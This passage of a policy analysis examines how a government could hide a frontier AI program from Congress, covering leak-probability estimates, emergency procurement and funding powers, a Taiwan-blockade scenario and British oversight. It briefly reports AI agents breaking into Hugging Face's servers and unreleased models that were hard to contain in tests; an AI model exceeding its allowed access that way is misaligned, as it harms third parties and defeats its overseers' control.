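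The administration asked the labs to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the research and use it to make its own progress on breaking encryption. The matter stayed secret for months.

On November 30, Anthropic said that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical. PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports that on December 2 the NSA urged faster upgrades and said that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some systems now in use. Government agencies said the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but cryptocurrency prices plunged.

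When OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the discoveries on December 5, they said they had consulted the government on "what to disclose and when", as Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending*. So the companies and the executive branch had agreed on the timing of news that moved markets worldwide.

It is unknown whether any committee heard about the findings before December. Neither VandeHei nor Caputo and colleagues mention Congress in their accounts, but the intelligence committees' leaders could have known and been unable to say so. If the NSA did not tell them, its lawyers could have argued that it did not have to. Agencies must report significant intelligence activities, but the companies made these discoveries on their own computers, and a request to pause private research may not count as an intelligence activity. The committees' lawyers could answer that breaking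 codes is one of the NSA's main jobs, and that a new way to do it is plainly within the committees' oversight.

VandeHei called the handling of the findings "smart, proactive thinking". The companies and the agency warned the public before anyone is known to have used the weaknesses. That is a good defense of keeping the methods secret and delaying the announcement, but it does not explain why cleared members of the intelligence committees should also wait.

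### How long each secret lasted

| What officials kept secret | When the public learned of it | What remained secret |
|---|---|---|
| The tests and the threshold | June 2, from the order | The tests and the threshold |
| The voluntary framework | June 2, from the order | The full text |
| The labs' encryption findings | December 2, after several months | The methods |
| Models that officials rejected or pulled back | December 6, from VandeHei | Which models, in most cases |

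The order publicly set a deadline for the framework, so senators, journalists and lawyers knew which document to ask for and when to expect it. This led to a public dispute within days of the deadline, but the government was still withholding all seven pages three months later.

The encryption findings were easier to keep secret because no published order or deadline gave outsiders a reason to ask about them. No court or committee is known to have forced their disclosure. The NSA disclosed them because owners of vulnerable systems had to upgrade, and it could not warn them all privately. If a model had instead found a new way to read a foreign government's messages, the agency would not have had that reason to go public.

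## How many people would have to keep quiet

People at three AI companies and at least two government agencies knew about the encryption findings of 2026, which stayed secret for months. A frontier AI program would have to stay hidden from Congress for years. The risk of a leak depends on how many people know about the program and whether they know its purpose or only that secret work is going on.

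### Builders, researchers and officials

A government-built site would involve the most people, nearly all of them in construction. Epoch AI priced a gigawatt of servers at $44 billion, including $14 billion for the site and its construction. If a quarter of that $14 billion paid for labor, at an assumed $200,000 per worker per year including benefits, it would cover 17,500 years of work, or nearly 6,000 people on site for three years. The total number of workers would be higher because crews turn over. The Manhattan Project employed almost four times as many people in total as at its peak.

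The builders would know the address and the size of the electrical load. Suppliers would know how many chillers and transformers they had shipped, and guards would know who came through the gate. Hardly any of them would need to know what the computers were for.

Far fewer people would train the model. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, a month before it released GPT-4 (Pasricha, *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*). The leading companies are much bigger now. Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to figures from its stock market filing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million*, 2026). But those totals include people who sell to and support millions of customers, and a secret program with one customer would need far fewer of them.

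These rough estimates assume a research team of 200 to 500 at a government-built site and a much smaller one on rented computers.

| Program | People who know that something is there | People who know what it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Government-built site, 1 GW | 10,000 or more, mostly builders and suppliers | 500 to 1,500 |
| Rented classified computing | Several hundred, mostly at the cloud company | 50 to 300 |
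| Secret access to a company model | Hundreds or thousands who know about the model | 20 to 100 who know how the government uses it |

If an agency secretly used a company's unreleased model, the company's researchers might all know from testing that the model could break into banks' computer systems, without knowing that the agency was using it. Only the few officials and executives who knew about the agency's use could tell Congress the whole story.

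### A formula for leaks

The best-known attempt to turn such numbers into a probability comes from a physicist writing about conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, published in the journal PLOS ONE, wanted to show that nobody could have faked the Moon landings or hidden a cure for cancer, because too many people would have had to keep quiet. He assumed that a single leak, deliberate or accidental, exposes the secret, and that each person who knows it has the same small chance of leaking every year. For a group whose size stays constant, the formula is:

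- L = 1 − e^(−tφ)
- φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

L is the probability that the secret has come out after t years, N is the number of people who know it, and p is each person's yearly chance of exposing it. φ is the expected number of exposures per year.

Grimes's lowest value for p is 4.09 in a million. Suppose 2,000 people know the purpose of a government-built AI site, which is more than the table allows for. Then φ is about 0.008, and the chance of exposure within three years is 2.4%. If 125,000 people knew, about the number who worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak, φ would be 0.40 and the chance of exposure would be 70%.

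The Manhattan Project comparison is misleading, though, because most of the project's workers never knew they were helping to build a bomb. Grimes counts only people with adequate knowledge of a deception toward N. Dividing up the work therefore protects a secret even when the workforce is very large.

Grimes's *Correction* (2016), published five weeks after the original paper, fixed an error in the equations for a shrinking group. They had let the probability that a secret had already come out fall as the people who knew it died, which is impossible. The results for a group of constant size did not change.

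The correction left another flaw in place. Because φ can never exceed 1, the formula gives any secret at least a 5% chance of lasting three years, even if a million people share it. Using N × p for φ would avoid this. It would raise the estimated chance of a leak within three years from 70% to 78% for 125,000 people and leave it at 2.4% for 2,000 people, so the flaw matters little for a program of realistic size.

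### Where the leak rate comes from

The value of p matters much more. Grimes estimated it from three secrets that insiders exposed, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each came out. One was PRISM, the NSA's collection of data from internet companies, which the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Another was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. The third was the FBI laboratory's use of unreliable forensic tests.

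| Case | People assumed to know | Years to exposure | Yearly leaks per million people | Result for 2,000 people over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 | 2.4% |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 | 2.5% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 | 69% |

Estimates for the same 2,000 people range from almost certain secrecy to likely exposure, depending on which case supplies the rate. The two low rates also rest on counting whole organizations. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case are the NSA's entire staff, and Grimes accepts that far fewer would have known about the program. If a tenth of them did, the 2.4% chance of exposure becomes 21%. He deliberately chose high headcounts to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt, which suits an argument that the Moon landings were real but makes the 4-in-a-million rate a poor forecast for an actual secret program.

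The estimate is also biased in the other direction, because all three secrets came out. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, a philosophical critique, calls Grimes's study "seriously flawed in multiple ways" and points out that nobody knows how many conspiracies succeed. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), one critic called the input values "completely unsupportable". Grimes concedes that using only exposed cases could make his rate too high, but thinks his generous headcounts outweigh this. He may be right, but three cases are too few to settle it.

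The formula also assumes that people act independently and are equally able to expose the program. Neither assumption holds for an AI program. Colleagues talk to one another, and one alarming test result could give fifty of them a reason to speak in the same week. A researcher who has seen the results can also expose far more than an electrician.

The effect of group size holds despite these criticisms. For a small group, halving the number of people who know roughly halves the risk of a leak, whatever the true rate at which people leak.

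### What AI company staff already disclose

At Grimes's rate of 4 leaks per million people a year, a company with Anthropic's 5,300 employees would have one serious leak about every 46 years. AI companies leak much more often than that. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Even if only ten of the sources were employees, out of an assumed 20,000 at the two companies together, this one article would imply a rate over a hundred times higher than Grimes's.

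That comparison is not an entirely fair test of the formula. Mills's sources talked about worries and debates, which is much less serious than handing over a classified file, and an engineer with a clearance would risk prison for talking. But the article describes the situation in which officials could most easily have secret access to a company's model. If companies stop releasing their best models, legislators will depend more on employees to learn what those models can do. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

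Documents also leak. *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026) described the contents of Anthropic's stock market filing about a month before the public version appeared. Bankers and lawyers also work on such filings, so the leak may not have come from the company's staff.

Money gives employees a reason to stay quiet. OpenAI's British arm spent an average of £2.3 million per employee in 2025, mostly on salaries and share awards (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). An employee who owns that much stock loses money if they damage the company. But one who has already sold a few million dollars' worth can afford to lose their job.

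In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details.

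The three fired researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate how OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Balesni worked with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

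Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared. The letter said communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement inside the company. That seems plausible on either account, since colleagues had seen three people lose their jobs over contacts with outsiders. But the dismissals also led to a public letter, posts on X and news stories around the world, and researchers dismissed from a classified program could not safely have written any of these.

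### People who could not join

The US government normally gives security clearances only to US citizens. Many researchers at American AI companies are foreign citizens, though there seems to be no public count, and some work abroad. OpenAI's British arm averaged 110 staff in 2025. An agency that wanted to borrow a company's best team would have to leave out some of its members. The people left out would know which colleagues had stopped discussing their work, and they would not have signed a secrecy agreement with the government.

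Outsiders have correctly inferred a secret project from a gap in publications before. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, suspected that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it.

A similar gap would be harder to interpret in AI because companies already withhold much of their research. Thirty quiet transfers would also be hard to notice, since Anthropic's workforce grew by an average of about 200 people a month between the end of 2024 and September 2026. But if a government-built project moved two hundred well-known researchers to the same part of the Midwest, rumors would start within weeks.

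### If AI systems do the research

A program would need fewer people if AI did more of the work. The 2025 essay *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* makes this argument about companies. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they soon surpass people in every field. The essay argues that a very small team of scientists might direct thousands of AI workers, which don't change jobs or talk to reporters and are easier to supervise than people. This is its response to skeptics who say that nobody could hide an intelligence explosion because hundreds of researchers would know.

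Involving fewer people could greatly reduce the risk of exposure. At the leak rate of the FBI case, 500 people would have a 29% chance of exposing a secret within three years, compared with 4% for 50 people.

AI agents now do a substantial part of this work. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents had completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's stock market filing to mean that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

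So far, though, automation has not made the companies smaller. Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold while AI took over much of the work. A company in a race may use both more people and more AI, and a secret program could choose to stay small and work more slowly. But it would still need people to check the results, since agents finish only 46% of such tasks.

A classified program's agents can also expose it. If they broke into someone else's servers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, the victim's security staff might be the first outsiders to learn of the program.

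The essay concedes that visible data centers and foreign spies would make secrecy harder, and that companies need to show investors something. It replies that a government could pay instead, though state money would bring some parts of government into the secret. It concludes that a secret intelligence explosion is somewhat unlikely but plausible. The writer would "be surprised if all important government decision-makers were well-informed", particularly if the state took over the project's security.

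Automating research would not reduce the number of electricians needed, and would only slightly reduce the number of officials who approve the money. It would make the most difference for programs that use rented computing or secret access, where researchers are a large share of the people who know.

### Proof for a legislator

A leak does not always expose a secret, though Grimes's formula assumes it does. Security officers on the Manhattan Project dealt with more than 1,500 leaks, yet most of Congress learned the project's purpose only after Hiroshima.

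In the essay's scenario, an AI researcher announces online that an intelligence explosion has begun. Readers who have heard years of exaggerated claims about AI would probably dismiss the announcement. Pointing to huge new data centers wouldn't help, because companies are building them everywhere. A commenter replied that the whistleblower would need proof, such as the model's outputs, logs of it doing research on its own, or enough internal correspondence.

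Members of Congress can question officials, unlike the public, but rumors are a poor basis for questions. If a member asks whether an agency is "secretly building superintelligence", a witness can truthfully say no even if the agency is adapting a company's model in a rented hall. Employees and contractors of intelligence agencies can lawfully take an "urgent concern" to the intelligence committees through an inspector general.

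The most useful evidence may come from the people who understand the program least, because they may know details that committee staff can check. A clerk might remember a task order number, which staff could use to request the document, and an electrician might know the address of a windowless building with 100 megawatts of cooling, which staff could visit. An engineer can describe what the model does, but the agency could dispute the claim.

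## What emergency powers would unlock

A president who wanted a secret AI program would ordinarily need money, chips, a building and electricity, and would usually have to notify committees before work began. In a crisis, emergency laws could remove many of the practical obstacles within days. They do much less to remove the duty to tell Congress, and some require additional notices.

### Chips

The Defense Production Act of 1950 would help most. It lets the president make a company accept any contract that he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" and fill it before its other customers' orders, according to the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*. He doesn't have to declare an emergency. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities, so he could order a cloud company to set aside a data hall, or Nvidia to ship chips to the Pentagon before shipping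 them to Microsoft.

Before controlling the general civilian distribution of a product, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the market. Rationing Nvidia's whole output would count as controlling general distribution, but redirecting one shipment of chips hardly would.

A company that receives one of these *rated orders* must generally accept it, and a willful violation is a crime. Most rated orders carry a "DO" rating, which puts them ahead of all unrated business. The few rated "DX" go ahead of DO orders too. Under Commerce Department rules, a supplier has ten working days to accept or reject a DX order, and must put the same rating on its orders to its own suppliers.

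Officials don't have to tell Congress about individual orders. An interagency committee reports on them once a year to the House Financial Services and Senate Banking committees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Neither committee normally handles secret military programs. Congress's joint committee on defense production stopped operating in 1977, Levin (2025) told a House subcommittee.

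The president can't use the act to command TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Berg and Ho warn that in a war over Taiwan, Nvidia might be unable to supply a national project, so the president would mostly be redirecting chips already in the United States.

The act's main powers are also temporary. The president signed a stopgap spending law on September 2, 2026, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026), and it extended those powers only to December 11. Congress has let them lapse at least twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in late 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The earlier lapse spanned the Gulf War.

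The government can use other laws during a lapse. A 1975 law preserves the power to give priority to orders for energy equipment. The Selective Service Act lets the president place compulsory orders for goods that Congress has authorized for the armed forces, and take over a plant whose owner refuses to fill them.

### Pooling several companies

A national project might need rival companies to share chips and researchers, which could violate antitrust law. The Defense Production Act offers antitrust immunity to companies that join a government-approved *voluntary agreement*. This provision does not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

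The president must first find that conditions may pose "a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". President Trump used those words in a memorandum to the Pentagon on June 11, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. Officials acting for him must then consult the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission at least ten days before approaching companies. The Energy Department's rules require seven days' public notice of meetings to develop an agreement, according to PolicyRisk's *DOE Sets Ground Rules for Defense Industry Antitrust Teamwork*.

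Officials who wanted secrecy would therefore avoid a voluntary agreement. They could sign a separate contract with each company instead, as the Pentagon did with its eight classified AI suppliers. The companies would lose the antitrust immunity, but they would need it less if each dealt only with the government.

### Money

Declaring an emergency lets the president draw on money that Congress provided for other purposes, or sometimes promise money before Congress provides it, but it doesn't let him create an appropriation.

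| Power | Trigger | Main limit | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon transfer authority | An unforeseen military need of higher priority | Several billion dollars a year, and nothing Congress has refused to fund | Congress, promptly; by custom the defense committees approve large transfers beforehand |
| Defense Production Act loans and purchases | A finding that industry can't otherwise meet a defense need | Purchases above $50 million need an act of Congress | House Financial Services and Senate Banking committees |
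| Feed and Forage Act | Military needs that exceed this year's money | Only clothing, food, fuel, quarters, transport and medical supplies | Congress, immediately |
| Emergency military construction | A declared war, or a declared emergency that requires the armed forces | Unspent construction money; outside a declared war, $500 million per emergency and $100 million for projects in the United States | Defense committees, with the estimated cost |
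| Public Law 85-804, which lets agencies change contracts for defense reasons | A declared war or national emergency | Large commitments must wait 60 days while Congress is in session | Armed services committees, for large commitments |
| CIA spending on the director's certificate | A confidential, extraordinary or emergency purpose | Money the CIA already has | The ordinary rules for the intelligence committees |

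The Pentagon's transfer authority is the most practical of these powers for buying computers, but the Pentagon can ignore the custom of asking congressional committees for approval first. It did so in 2019, when it moved $2.5 billion to help build a wall on the Mexican border. The committees found out because the law required notice.

Loans and purchases under the Defense Production Act would be easier to conceal from committees that follow defense. During a declared emergency, the president can waive both the notices and the need for an act of Congress. Trump invoked the waiver for energy projects in April 2026, as President Biden had for supply chains in 2023. Both waivers were public. An October memorandum on petroleum was also public but named no projects, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). Roll Call's *Defense Production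 Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) still traced some of the act's money to particular projects, including a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

The Civil War-era Feed and Forage Act could fund generator fuel but not servers. The CIA's power is narrower than its reputation suggests. The director can certify that the agency spent money properly instead of showing receipts to auditors, but the certificate doesn't provide new money or remove the requirement that Congress has authorized the activity.

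Stopgap spending laws are another obstacle. The one in force until December 11 generally bars the Pentagon from starting new production, and an emergency declaration does not by itself lift that ban. Lawyers would have to describe the project as part of existing work.

### Buildings, power and contracts

Emergency construction authority is nearly useless for a government-built site because it is limited to $100 million. Epoch AI originally estimated that land, buildings and their equipment cost $14 billion per gigawatt, so $100 million would pay for a site of about 7 megawatts. The secretary of defense would do better to put computers in an existing hall.

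Electricity is easier to get quickly. The Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order power plants to run and utilities to connect lines during a war or a shortage. The department has publicly posted such orders, including those that kept old coal plants open in 2025. Berg and Ho suggested that the government could also requisition nearby power plants under the Defense Production Act. But Congress let the act's general power to requisition property lapse in 1953, so officials would have to rely on priorities and allocations. In December 2026 the Interior Department issued a rule for rated energy orders, according to Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026).

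If the site made its own power, its turbines would need air permits. The president can exempt a federal facility from the Clean Air Act's requirements for a year at a time if this is "in the paramount interest of the United States", but he must report the exemptions to Congress each January. President Clinton used a similar power over hazardous waste law in 1995, after former workers at Area 51, the secret Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, sued over the burning of toxic waste there. He exempted the base from rules that would require disclosing classified information. Presidents then renewed the exemption every year in a public document, which confirmed that the base existed without revealing its work.

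Agencies can avoid open bidding without an emergency. They can limit competition if advertising a need would compromise national security, or if the need is unusually urgent. They can't use the national security exception merely because a contract is classified. They normally publish their reasons for limiting competition after signing the contract, but can withhold them to protect secrets. A broader exception for the "public interest" requires 30 days' notice to Congress, so officials seeking secrecy would choose another one.

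A company might hesitate to train a dangerous model for the government without protection from lawsuits. Public Law 85-804 could address this by letting an agency promise to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous work. Such a promise may cost the government nothing for years, and agencies must record it publicly only if the president considers that safe for national security.

### Public declarations and secret drafts

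Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president who declares an emergency must immediately send the declaration to Congress and publish it in the Federal Register. He must also name the laws he is using, in the declaration or in later published orders, but he doesn't have to list the projects he pursues under them. He must send Congress significant orders too, but he can send classified ones confidentially.

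A president might not need to declare a new emergency. George W. Bush declared one after the September 11 attacks, and presidents have renewed it every year for more than two decades. Bush invoked the military construction power under it in November 2001. Lawyers could try to fit a new project under the same emergency, although they would have to explain how an AI model relates to terrorism.

Another law lets the president suspend publication in the Federal Register, but only in response to an attack or threatened attack on the continental United States. A blockade of Taiwan would not by itself meet that test, though a credible threat to American cities might.

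The government also drafts emergency orders in advance and in secret. Officials began preparing *presidential emergency action documents* during the Eisenhower administration, for use after a nuclear attack. They include draft proclamations, executive orders and messages to Congress that a president could sign at once. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, found from Justice Department budget requests that 56 were in effect in 2018. The government has never released one, and there is no public evidence that a president has ever signed one.

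Older records describe plans to detain people without trial, censor news and search homes. Records from the George W. Bush administration suggest that later draft orders dealt with control of communications networks. Nobody outside the government knows whether any draft concerns AI. The drafts give the president no new powers, and if he signed one that relied on the National Emergencies Act, he would have to publish notice that he had invoked it. But Congress has no established right to read the drafts beforehand. A 2020 bill from Senator Edward Markey that would have required presidents to share them did not pass.

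### A crisis over Taiwan

Suppose China blockades Taiwan and shipments of new AI chips stop. The president wants the military to adapt a company's best model to naval intelligence and codebreaking. The Pentagon needs 100 megawatts of servers for 100 days, and a company has an empty, powered hall on one of its campuses. The servers cost about $3 billion at Epoch AI's original price and are equivalent to roughly 120,000 H100 chips.

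In the table's scenario, officials follow every law but choose the options that draw the least attention. On the first day, the secretary of defense approves a DX rating, puts the project in a special access program and moves money from a delayed weapons program. Nvidia sends the project chips it was about to deliver to a commercial customer.

| Time | What falls due | Who receives it | What officials could withhold or delay |
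|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | Emergency declaration, if the president makes one | Congress and the public | Any mention of AI |
| Week 1 | Report within 48 hours if he sends forces into hostilities | The House speaker and the Senate's president pro tempore | The public text, by classifying the report |
| Week 1 | Notice of the special access program | Armed services and appropriations committees | Details, which could go orally to 8 to 12 leaders |
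| Weeks 1 and 2 | Notice of the $3 billion transfer | Defense committees | The purpose, behind a title such as "classified computing" |
| Week 2 | Replies to the rated orders | The Pentagon, from suppliers | The project's name and purpose |
| Week 5 | End of the 30-day wait, when the program may lawfully start | Nobody | Nothing |
| Week 19 | End of the training run | No fixed notice outside the intelligence rules | The results, until the next briefing |
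| About month 9 | First report on the cost of the emergency | Congress | Classified details, in a secret annex |
| The following year | Annual report on rated orders | House Financial Services and Senate Banking committees | The project's identity |

A few leaders would learn of the program about a month before training started. They could object in time, but only during a blockade and without most of their staff. The model would be finished about five months before Congress received the first routine report on what the emergency cost.

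The 30-day wait is the main delay the Pentagon could not lawfully shorten. If officials gave the work to a nuclear weapons laboratory and used its waiver, training could start as soon as the computers were running, perhaps in week 3. Classifying the program as ordinary Top Secret would also avoid the wait. The defense committees would still receive the transfer notice, and they would probably notice a $3 billion line for computers during a chip shortage.

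### Priority orders spread the secret

Rated orders that speed up a project also reveal it to outsiders. If the Pentagon sent such orders to 30 companies for servers, switches, transformers and cooling equipment, and each company ordered from ten suppliers, about 330 companies would have paperwork showing a top-priority defense project. If five people handled the order at each company, about 1,650 people would know the project existed. That is several times the number who would know of a rented hall in peacetime, although hardly any of the 1,650 would know what the computers were for.

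The Pentagon could more easily hide an order with the ordinary DO rating, because it places an estimated 300,000 rated orders a year, nearly all of them DO. But in a war over Taiwan, missile and radar programs would also be ordering chips with DO ratings, so the AI project would probably need the rarer and more conspicuous DX. Berg and Ho note that the Manhattan Project could use a similar top rating, AAA. That project's suppliers worked under wartime censorship.

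The customer who lost the chips would also ask questions. Federal law protects a supplier from lawsuits for delays caused by a rated order, so Nvidia would have a strong reason to tell the customer about the order. If the customer were a large listed company, it might have to warn its investors about the delay.

A president who cared most about secrecy would take capacity from one cloud company rather than intervene in the supply chain. The government would need to send only one allocation order to one legal department, and the company could tell its customers that the data hall was down for maintenance. The president would get less computing power this way, but the government would also disclose less information.

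### Can a president withhold notice?

Presidents have claimed that the Constitution sometimes lets them delay notice that a statute requires. In a 1989 letter to the Senate intelligence committee, George H. W. Bush promised to report covert actions within a few days if he could not report them beforehand. He wrote that any longer delay would rest on his constitutional authority. George W. Bush later reserved the right to start special access programs before the statutory 30-day wait ended.

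Supporters of this view rely on the president's role as commander in chief and on *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a Supreme Court case about a worker's security clearance. The Court wrote that the president's control over national security information comes mainly from the Constitution and doesn't depend on a grant from Congress. Supporters also argue that a crisis may move faster than 30 days. During the Iran hostage crisis, President Carter told Congress about a plan to smuggle six American diplomats out of Tehran only after they were safe, and a leak could have gotten them killed.

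Opponents answer that the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies and forbids anyone to take money from the Treasury without an appropriation. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is "at its lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. Opponents also point out that *Egan* allowed for cases in which Congress "specifically has provided otherwise", as the notice laws do. The law professors David Barron and Martin Lederman found in 2008 that presidents rarely claimed a right to defy wartime statutes before the mid-twentieth century.

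No court has settled whether a president may withhold notice of a secret program. Carter had the strongest case for delay, because the danger was immediate and ended within weeks. A training run is a weaker case because it lasts months, the hardware takes time to arrive, and telling eight congressional leaders would not slow it down. In a blockade, a president would have a better argument for skipping the 30-day wait than for telling nobody.

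Still, one precedent favors presidents in practice. In 2014 the Obama administration exchanged five Taliban detainees for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl without giving Congress the required 30 days' notice, arguing that delay would endanger his life. The Government Accountability Office concluded that the Pentagon had broken the law and spent nearly $1 million without authority, but nobody faced charges.

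### What Congress can do afterward

Congress can end a declared emergency with a joint resolution, but the president can veto it. In 2019 Congress passed two resolutions to end the emergency Trump had declared for the border wall. He vetoed both, and neither chamber had the two-thirds majority needed to override him. Lawsuits did not stop construction either, because the Supreme Court allowed it to continue while the cases went on.

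An official who knowingly spends money without an appropriation commits a crime under the Antideficiency Act, but no one is known to have been prosecuted under it. Individual members of Congress usually can't sue over a loss of legislative power. A committee can subpoena records and witnesses, though a dispute over classified files may take years.

Legislators have more power over next year's money. They can forbid further spending on a named program in a defense bill that the president needs to sign, and withhold unrelated money until he explains himself. These measures work well against a construction project that needs three years of funding, but poorly against a finished model. By month 9 of the Taiwan example, the military could have copied the model to several networks, where it would cost little to run. Congress would have to order its deletion and confirm that no agency had kept a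 copy.

Because the Defense Production Act is authorized for short periods, Congress can end its main powers by letting them lapse, which the president cannot veto. A House bill, which the Financial Services Committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026, would let the president issue most rated orders only during a declared emergency, disaster or public health emergency, and would abolish his power to waive notice of loans and purchases. A crisis program that relied on rated orders would then need a public declaration. The bill would also extend the act to September 2031, so Congress would lose its frequent chances to let it lapse.

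## Secret AI programs in allied parliaments

American law requires officials to tell at least a few members of Congress about most secret programs before they start. The United Kingdom, Australia and Canada have no such general rule. Each has one body of legislators with access to secrets, and it mostly learns what it asks about or what the agencies choose to report.

### What the British committee sees

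Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both houses of Parliament. Under the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, the prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and each house then appoints its own members. The committee may examine the spending, administration, policy and operations of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. A memorandum agreed with the prime minister also lets it examine the intelligence units of three government departments.

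The committee can look into a particular operation only if it is over and of significant national interest, if the prime minister asks, or if the agencies volunteer the information. Training a model would probably count as spending or administration, so the committee could ask about it, but using the model to read a foreign government's messages would be an operation.

When the committee asks for information, the agency must either provide it or report that a minister has decided to withhold it. The minister may withhold "sensitive information" if national security requires it. The act's definition covers sources, methods, operations and anything a foreign government supplied and does not agree to disclose. The committee at least learns from a refusal that information is being withheld, but the act doesn't oblige an agency to mention a program that nobody has asked about.

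In practice the agencies send the committee quarterly reports, and the committee sees each agency's budget, while the public sees only a combined figure. The prime minister can remove passages from the committee's reports, but the reports must then state that something is missing.

The committee's ability to use these powers has shrunk. Its staff are employed by the Cabinet Office, which includes two units the committee oversees. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) says the government agreed in 2013 to fund about 15 posts and a budget of £1.84 million. By 2024/25 it was funding nine posts and £1.425 million, although the organizations the committee oversees were spending £3 billion a year more than in 2014. The committee wrote that problems with its staffing, independence and remit had at times left it "unable to perform its statutory functions". Cabinet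 Office minister Dan Jarvis has since said in a written answer, *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026), that the department had agreed to the funding increase the committee requested.

Elections leave another gap, because committee members lose their posts when Parliament dissolves. Britain's committee had no members for 200 days, from the dissolution on May 30, 2024, until December 16. An agency could have finished two 100-day training runs in that time.

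The memorandum that defines the committee's wider remit had also not changed since 2013, although the government has spread security work to other departments. The committee complains that the ordinary parliamentary committees meant to oversee those departments can't routinely handle classified files. The memorandum doesn't cover the technology department, which includes the AI Security Institute, the body that tests companies' models for the British government. If the institute found that an unreleased model could break a cipher and told only the technology secretary, the Intelligence and Security Committee would have no clear right to ask about it.

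### A closed report on the cloud

In May 2021 the committee opened an inquiry into the agencies' use of cloud computing, the kind of arrangement that could hide an AI program. That October the Financial Times reported that the agencies had bought a high-security cloud system from Amazon. *UK Intelligence Agencies and the Commercial Cloud*, an analysis from the London defense institute RUSI, raised concerns about relying on foreign suppliers and questions about who would oversee such systems.

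The committee took more than four and a half years to finish its report. Prime Minister Keir Starmer (2026) told Parliament in a three-sentence statement, *Intelligence and Security Committee*, that he had received the report in January and replied in March. Neither document is public, so nine legislators know the committee's conclusions and the rest of Parliament knows only that it reached some. The British arrangement can give a few people real understanding of a secret system, but much more slowly than an agency could train a model.

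Other members can still obtain facts through written questions. In February 2026 an MP asked about a Ministry of Defence contract with Google for computing at the Secret level. Defense minister Luke Pollard (2026) replied in *Military Intelligence*, another written answer, that the £400 million contract was awarded on September 8, 2025.

The House of Commons can also vote to demand government papers through a motion called a *humble address*, as it did in February 2026 over Lord Mandelson, a former ambassador to Washington. Catherine Little (2026), the top official at the Cabinet Office, told the committee in November that her staff would review a further batch of those papers and send the committee any that might need redacting to protect national security or international relations. That puts a check on the government's redactions. But a government with a majority can usually defeat such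 a motion, and members have to know which papers to demand.

### Australia and Canada

Australia's Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security works under the Intelligence Services Act 2001. After consulting other parties, the government's leaders nominate members for each house to appoint. The government has a majority on the committee, which reviews the administration and spending of six agencies, including their annual accounts.

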